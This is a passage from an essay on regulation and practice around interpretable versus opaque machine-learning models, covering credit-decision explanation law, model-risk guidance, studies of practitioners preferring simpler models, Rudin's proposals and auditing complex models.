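In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected credit applicants to the specific, principal reasons for the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. The lender has to explain the individual decision, and it may use any model for which it can give accurate reasons.

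Bank regulators are interested more broadly in whether models work. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. The new guidance mentions "interpretability measures" once, listing them with comparisons to other models as ways to check that a model's design is sound when its theory is hard to evaluate. A bank could therefore follow the guidance without interpreting the model.

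Much of the rest of the guidance concerns testing. The regulators recommend trying a model on data from outside the training sample and from a different period, then comparing its predictions with real outcomes while it is in use. A lender that trains a model on loans from 2020 to 2023 and tests it on loans from 2025 will notice some distribution shifts that a random test set would miss. The regulators also recommend that independent experts challenge each model and that the managers who use it question unexpected results. They say this strengthens "both model understanding and model quality", which is similar to Rudin's account of how engineers improved the manhole model.

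The guidance also gives banks a mild incentive to choose simpler models. It treats complexity as a source of risk and recommends more rigorous testing for more complex models, so a bank that picks a short scorecard over a boosted ensemble can expect less work. The incentive is mild because the regulators say they will not criticise a bank for ignoring the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three regulators, also withdraws 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and says the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use AI.

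### How a company can comply

Suppose a lender uses a generalised additive model (GAM) and refuses an applicant. Compared with the average applicant, she loses 0.9 points for using most of her available credit, 0.5 for a recent missed payment and 0.1 for a short credit history. The lender can give the first two reasons in its refusal letter, and they are exactly what the model computed.

A lender with a boosted ensemble can write a similar letter using an attribution method, without changing the model. The reasons depend partly on choices the lender makes. For example, an applicant's income may be average among all applicants but low among those the lender accepts. Income will then be a reason for refusal only if the lender compares her with the accepted applicants. Different attribution methods can also rank the reasons differently. Rudin complained in 2018 that the GDPR left it unclear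 whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model, and warned that poor explanations could undermine the law.

Writing such letters could still lead a lender to change its model. A letter refusing someone credit for having too little debt would look absurd, so the lender might force predicted risk never to fall as debt rises. If risk really does rise with debt, this constraint should reduce overfitting, because it makes the model less flexible without ruling out the true relationship. If risk sometimes falls as debt rises, the constraint makes the model less accurate. The lender might also drop a feature it would be embarrassed to name, such as the applicant's type of phone. That would improve later predictions if the feature was only temporarily connected with repayment, but a feature that is embarrassing to name may still predict repayment well.

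Explanations sent to the public could also help people outside the company correct its errors. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions. Someone told that a missed payment counted against her may know that she never missed one. Her complaint fixes her own record, and if the lender investigates why it was wrong, it may find the same error in thousands of others. The model improves only if the complaint reaches the people who maintain the training data.

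The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers on complying with Article 13, recommends explainability techniques to make a system's operation transparent and to supply information about its outputs. Adding such tools is an easy way to comply, but the guide does not show how many companies do so.

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt and colleagues interviewed people at about 30 organisations. They found that most explanations went to machine-learning engineers, who used them to debug models, rather than to the people the models affected. So some developers already use explanations to look for faults because it helps them in their work. A law that entitles applicants to an explanation adds a different task, which a legal department could handle without the engineers. The interviews don't show whether the debugging made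 the models more accurate.

### When practitioners choose the simpler model

Organisations sometimes prefer a readable model even when no law requires one. In *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, Hammann and Wouters (2025) studied experts at a German carmaker who estimate what a new product will cost while engineers are still designing it. In several versions of a task like their own work, the experts chose between three kinds of model. Gradient boosted regression, an ensemble method, was the most accurate but the hardest to explain. The others were linear regression and case-based reasoning, which estimates the cost of a new part from similar earlier ones.

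The experts usually chose one of the simpler models over the more accurate boosted model, which they preferred in only a few situations. Hammann and Wouters think the reason is task uncertainty, the gap between the information people need for a task and the information they have. When experts are unsure of the facts, they want to question a model, compare its estimate with their own and see how the estimate changes under different assumptions. They also have to defend the estimate to designers and senior managers.

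The results mostly fit this account. Explainability mattered more when the project was unpredictable, the estimate covered a complete product, the expected cost was far from its target, or development was at an early stage. Hammann and Wouters also expected its importance to depend on whether the company had made a similar product before, but they do not list this among the conditions that made a difference. Their direct and indirect measures of the experts' priorities gave different results, so they advise caution about the indirect measure.

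This is good evidence that people who have to use a model's output may give up accuracy to understand it, and that a company's own needs can have the same effect as an interpretability requirement. It also conflicts with Rudin's view in one respect, because the readable models in this case were less accurate and the experts knew it. But the experts may have had a sound reason to discount the measured accuracy. A car part at an early stage of design may differ from every part in the training data, so a model's accuracy on past parts is weak evidence of how well it will handle the new one. If the designers switch from steel to aluminium, an expert who can see that a linear model multiplied the part's weight by the price of steel can correct the estimate.

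Hammann and Wouters studied which model people preferred. To show that the preference led to better estimates, someone would have to compare the experts' final figures with the real costs once the products were in production. The study also covered only one company and one kind of task. Hammann and Wouters cite earlier work by Baryannis and colleagues in which people gave accuracy more weight when wrong predictions were expensive, so the result might differ in another business.

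### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin would go further than current law. Her first proposal would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A company that sold a black box would be accountable if someone produced an equally accurate interpretable model, and Rudin suggests that the sale could count as a form of false advertising.

Her second, less strict proposal would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurately interpretable methods perform on the same problem. Buyers and regulators could then judge whether any extra accuracy was worth the loss of understanding. To produce the figure, a company would have to train an interpretable model, which many would otherwise never try. This could change practice even without a ban, because a company that found the two models equally accurate might see little reason to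 keep the opaque one.

Rudin thinks the most serious obstacle is money. A company can charge for every prediction from a secret model, but few customers would pay repeatedly for three rules they could write on a card. She says she sees no way around this except policy. She also thinks secrecy weakens the incentive to build a good model, because a mistake in a risk score may keep someone in prison for extra years while the company that sold the score loses nothing. She compares this with the credit-rating agencies that misjudged mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. She proposes paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and then releasing it to the public, which she expects would appeal mostly to academics and charitable foundations.

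Rudin accepts that such a rule could also discourage companies from developing useful products if it were applied too broadly. One of her examples is BreezoMeter, whose air-quality ratings Google displayed during the 2018 California wildfires. BreezoMeter rated the air as good while people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin says BreezoMeter might never have developed its technology if it had been forced to make its models transparent, but in this case a free government index would have given a reliable answer.

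Companies also argue that people will manipulate a model once they know how it works. Rudin replies that a well-designed model should reward real improvement, so that someone who raises their credit score also becomes a better borrower. This is convincing for a feature like paying bills on time, but less so for one that only tends to accompany reliability, such as keeping the same phone number for years. Once applicants know about that feature, they can imitate it, and it will stop predicting repayment. Publishing the model would then create a distribution shift, although this risk would also give developers a reason to avoid such features.

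Rudin concedes that many organisations have no analysts trained to build interpretable models, but argues that for high-stakes decisions the extra effort still costs less than a flawed model. This is plausible for a bail score that courts use on thousands of people, but less plausible for a small clinic that could buy a finished product.

### Who decides what is equal

Both proposals depend on a comparison of accuracy, so someone has to decide how large a difference counts. Bin Tareaf and colleagues set a margin for AUC in the heart-attack survey, and by that margin the explainable boosting machine tied with every opaque model. Rudin's first proposal would therefore have ruled out all the opaque models. If any difference counted, a lead of 0.001 would have exempted the best opaque model.

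Small test sets make the decision harder. If two models disagree on a share $d$ of $n$ test cases and have similar accuracy, the standard error of the measured difference in their accuracies is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

If two models are tested on the same 1,000 cases and disagree on 10% of them, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 1 percentage point, so a measured lead of 1 point could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 cases, the standard error is about 0.1 points. A hospital with 1,000 records often couldn't tell whether the models were equally accurate, so the outcome would depend on who had the burden of proof. Many small organisations would have to use readable models if companies had to prove that their opaque models were better, as Rudin proposes, but hardly anyone would if regulators had to prove that the models were equal.

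The company would also have an interest in the result. It could spend months tuning its opaque model and only an afternoon on the interpretable one, and earlier comparisons show that tuning can determine which model ranks higher. Rudin expects fear of criticism to keep companies honest, but critics need the data to show that a better interpretable model exists. They have the public records from Broward County but not a bank's private loan files, so a regulator would have to check the bank's models or pay someone else to.

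The answer can also change over time. In the pneumonia project of the 1990s, neural networks clearly beat logistic regression, so Rudin's first proposal would have allowed hospitals to use the networks. Two decades later a GAM matched them, and the same rule would have forbidden them. The networks had probably learned the dangerous asthma pattern all along. A rule that compares accuracy on held-out data allows an opaque model whenever it scores higher, even if it does so by using a pattern that will fail in practice. The second proposal is better here because a hospital that had to train both models would at least have had a readable one to inspect.

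### Allowing complex models and auditing them

*Unpacking the Black Box*, by the economists Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess, examines the alternative, in which a regulator allows complex models but demands information about them. In their theoretical setting, the lender's interests differ somewhat from the regulator's, and the regulator can understand only a limited description of the lender's model. The regulator can either require a model simple enough to understand completely or allow a complex one and audit it using a simplified explanation.

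They find that requiring simple models is inefficient if the lender's interests are not too far from the regulator's and the best model is complex enough. Auditing can then do better, depending on the explanation tool used. Many tools try to describe a model's average behaviour as closely as possible, but a regulator gains more from one that targets how the lender might misbehave, such as by rejecting too many good borrowers from one racial group. In an application to consumer lending, complex models with targeted audits did better than simple transparent models for both the lender and the regulator.

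This is a strong argument against a general ban on opaque models, but it addresses only part of Rudin's case. In the theory, the regulator worries about a lender whose aims it knows and doesn't share. Rudin worries mainly about faults that the developer hasn't noticed either, and nobody can target an audit at a fault they don't suspect. The theory also leaves out the improvements people make to their data after reading a model. It is consistent with the experiments on fault-finding, where explanations helped most when people already knew what to look for.

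None of these works compares the quality of models that developers built with and without a mandate. The closest experiment, a 2024 trial of interpretability charts by Kaur and colleagues, did not require participants to build or repair anything. A direct test would follow similar lenders before and after a rule took effect and measure how well their models predicted defaults on loans made in later years. The AI Act may allow such a comparison, because its rules will apply to credit scoring from December 2027, but not to lenders outside the EU market. Researchers would need to start collecting the lenders' predictions before then.
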